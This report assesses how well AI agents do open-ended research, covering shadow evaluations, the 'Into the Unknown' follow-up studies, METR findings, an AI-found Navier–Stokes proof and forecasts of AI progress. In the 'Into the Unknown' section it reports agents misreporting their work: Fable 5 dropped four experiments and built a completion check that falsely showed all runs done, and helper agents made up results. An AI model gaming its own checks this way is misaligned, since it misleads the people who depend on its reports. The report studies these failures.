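Agents do better when they can improve a fixed measure through many small changes. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few training steps as possible. Humans had cut the number from 3,290 to 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

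### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research whose quality no single number can measure. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. One was how to control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect when data in a table has drifted from the kind of data a model usually handles. In what Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation", AI agents worked on the questions without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

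The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether reviewers accept them. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, extra money for experiments and open web access. It had six days to work, including an extension. The authors scored the finished papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personalities got 2 and the one on tables got 1.

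The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own early approaches, but the agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches to building a detector and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a kind of "proof by example", since a few failed attempts don't show that success is impossible.

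The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea. It did find a real dataset to work with, but otherwise failed in much the same way.

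Two papers are a very small sample. With no successes, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 66%. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. But bias is unlikely to have caused good papers to be rejected, because the scores were very low and the missing experiments were easy to identify.

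### Fifteen follow-up studies

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used more projects, with less expert attention to each. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, suggested 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About half the projects are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question, and nobody has done the work before.

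An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposed direction, and the conditions for success. It can use the internet and has no time limit. If it stops early, the testers restart it up to five times. It must return a paper, its code and a record of its experiments.

A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades the submission four times against two rubrics. One covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the records. The other covers the required files and the scientific conditions. An AI model drafted both rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. A submission is valid only if it passes every item.

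None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid. The table gives the results for five of the agents.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Submissions with full integrity | Submissions meeting at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
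| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The score of zero is partly due to the strict rule. An agent with an independent 83.6% chance of passing each item on a 20-item rubric would pass all 20 less than 3% of the time. Some items also require records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. But 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, which is a more serious failure.

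GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it graded its own submissions, so people need to check its lead. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' work logs themselves and found agents accepting their own work too easily in 58 of them. Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete.

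All 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model. Lee and colleagues' rubric is much broader, since it counts any mismatch between the paper and the code as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases in which the helpers had made up or misreported results. Careful instructions may therefore prevent some of these failures.

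### Choosing questions and judging results

People chose the question in all three studies, so none of them shows whether AI can find a good question by itself. The agents showed weak judgement later, when they had to decide whether a result was convincing or an approach was worth saving.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined judgement more directly in its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is similar to writing a commissioned problem, so models that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath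 may still be poor at creating a test like it.

Judging might improve quickly, though. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations rejected every draft, which is encouraging, but because every draft was bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognises quality or would reject everything.

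### Cost and checking

Misleading write-ups reduce the value of automated research, because someone has to check every result. Suppose AI can take over a share *f* of the work and does that share *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. With *f* = 0.8 and *k* = 100, the project goes about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 5 times faster, because people would still do the other fifth at the old speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the shadow-evaluation team, uses this law to argue that a few persistent bottlenecks could keep overall progress slow.

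There is nevertheless evidence that AI is speeding up AI research considerably. METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. On the simple model above, AI could double the pace only by speeding up at least half of the work. AI can therefore speed up research substantially before it can finish a project alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess the estimate.

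### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest evidence for rapid automation comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0,

where ν is the fluid's viscosity and *f* is an outside force. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that it can under a smooth outside force.

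About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. AI can therefore solve problems that need more than a few pages and a few hours.

People contributed the question, which the Clay Mathematics Institute stated precisely in 2000, and may also have contributed part of the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. Terence Tao describes the proof as heavily AI-assisted, so it is better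 evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

The problem also suited AI unusually well because everybody agreed that it mattered, it required no experiments, and a computer could check a finished proof exactly. InnovationEval also had a numerical score, but each attempt needed a slow training run with a noisy result, so an agent could mistake luck for progress or pass it off as progress. METR (2026) also notes that AI's contributions to research are more likely to be reported when they succeed, which makes the reports hard to generalise from.

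### Forecasts of test scores

People have forecast AI test scores with some success. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
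| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. The accuracy of the overall forecast must therefore be due in large part to people who answered afterwards.

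Forecasts that matched the score also did not accurately predict ability, because only about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the 2025 version of FrontierMath were sound. A model that scored 40% by solving only sound problems would have solved about 70% of them. The forecasters had no way of knowing this, and their forecasts would probably have been too low if all the problems had been sound.

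A prediction market was wrong in the same way. At one point, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 57% chance that the best score would stay below 35% and only a 27% chance that it would reach 40%.

Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam tended to be too high. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* at one point gave a 79% chance of a score above 40% by the end of 2025, and one person on social media predicted 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* lists the best result as 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the error depends on which runs count, since Grok 4 Heavy had already reached 44.4% with tools. Wrong answer keys also lowered the scores.

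An older study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. Forecasters in these surveys erred in both directions, but their largest errors were underestimates, especially of revenue. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence similarly made forecasts in the 2025 survey that were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. A good forecast of a test score is therefore a weak guide to how useful AI will be.

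### Forecasts of automated research

Some forecasts about research itself have also been too early, and others too late. In 2023, a survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers suggested AI might be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself as soon as 2028, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In mid-2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, as The Decoder reported. The tasks aren't identical, because Sol could use OpenAI's own training software, but the survey's forecast seems to have been about two years too late. METR still concluded at the time that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

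Before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their co-authors what they expected. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, which was, if anything, too optimistic. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen.

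The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much broader milestone, which is reached when most of its panel agree that a commercial AI system can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

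The benchmark question in the Institute's summary of these forecasts is about METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. The summary doesn't mention FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) uses the same measure to argue that AI has already automated a major part of AI R&D. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

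The panel expected slower progress than the trend implies. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a time horizon of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. If that horizon doubled every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, it would reach eight hours by about the end of October 2026.

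Time horizons have the same weakness as commissioned problems, since they rely mostly on tidy tasks with clear success criteria. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

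### Two readings of the same results

The tests can be read as early signs of automated research. In about two years, AI has solved short-answer problems, research lemmas and a few famous open problems, usually sooner than experts expected. The tests of whole projects also show rapid improvement. In *Into the Unknown*, no submission from Claude Opus 4.8 had full integrity, while 11 out of 15 from the newer GPT-6 Astra did. Owen and Bye say AI is far from automating R&D, but add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Agents can already do the engineering, and training may be able to supply what they lack, such as the habit of doubting their own results. AI can also speed up research without doing every part of it.

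On the other reading, the tests measure the part of research that is easiest to specify. Developers can train models on precisely stated problems with checkable answers, so we would expect fast progress there even if progress elsewhere were slow. In the three studies of whole projects, agents failed mainly at deciding what would count as good evidence and when to start again. The shadow-evaluation team thinks that faster progress on checkable tasks won't lead to explosive progress overall, but they acknowledge that explosive progress may not require the skills they tested.

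The two readings predict different results for the next shadow evaluations, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to run on more papers and with newer models. If the first is right, the authors' scores should rise within a year or two, much as FrontierMath scores did. If the second is right, agents will keep getting better at running the experiments, but the authors will still reject the papers.
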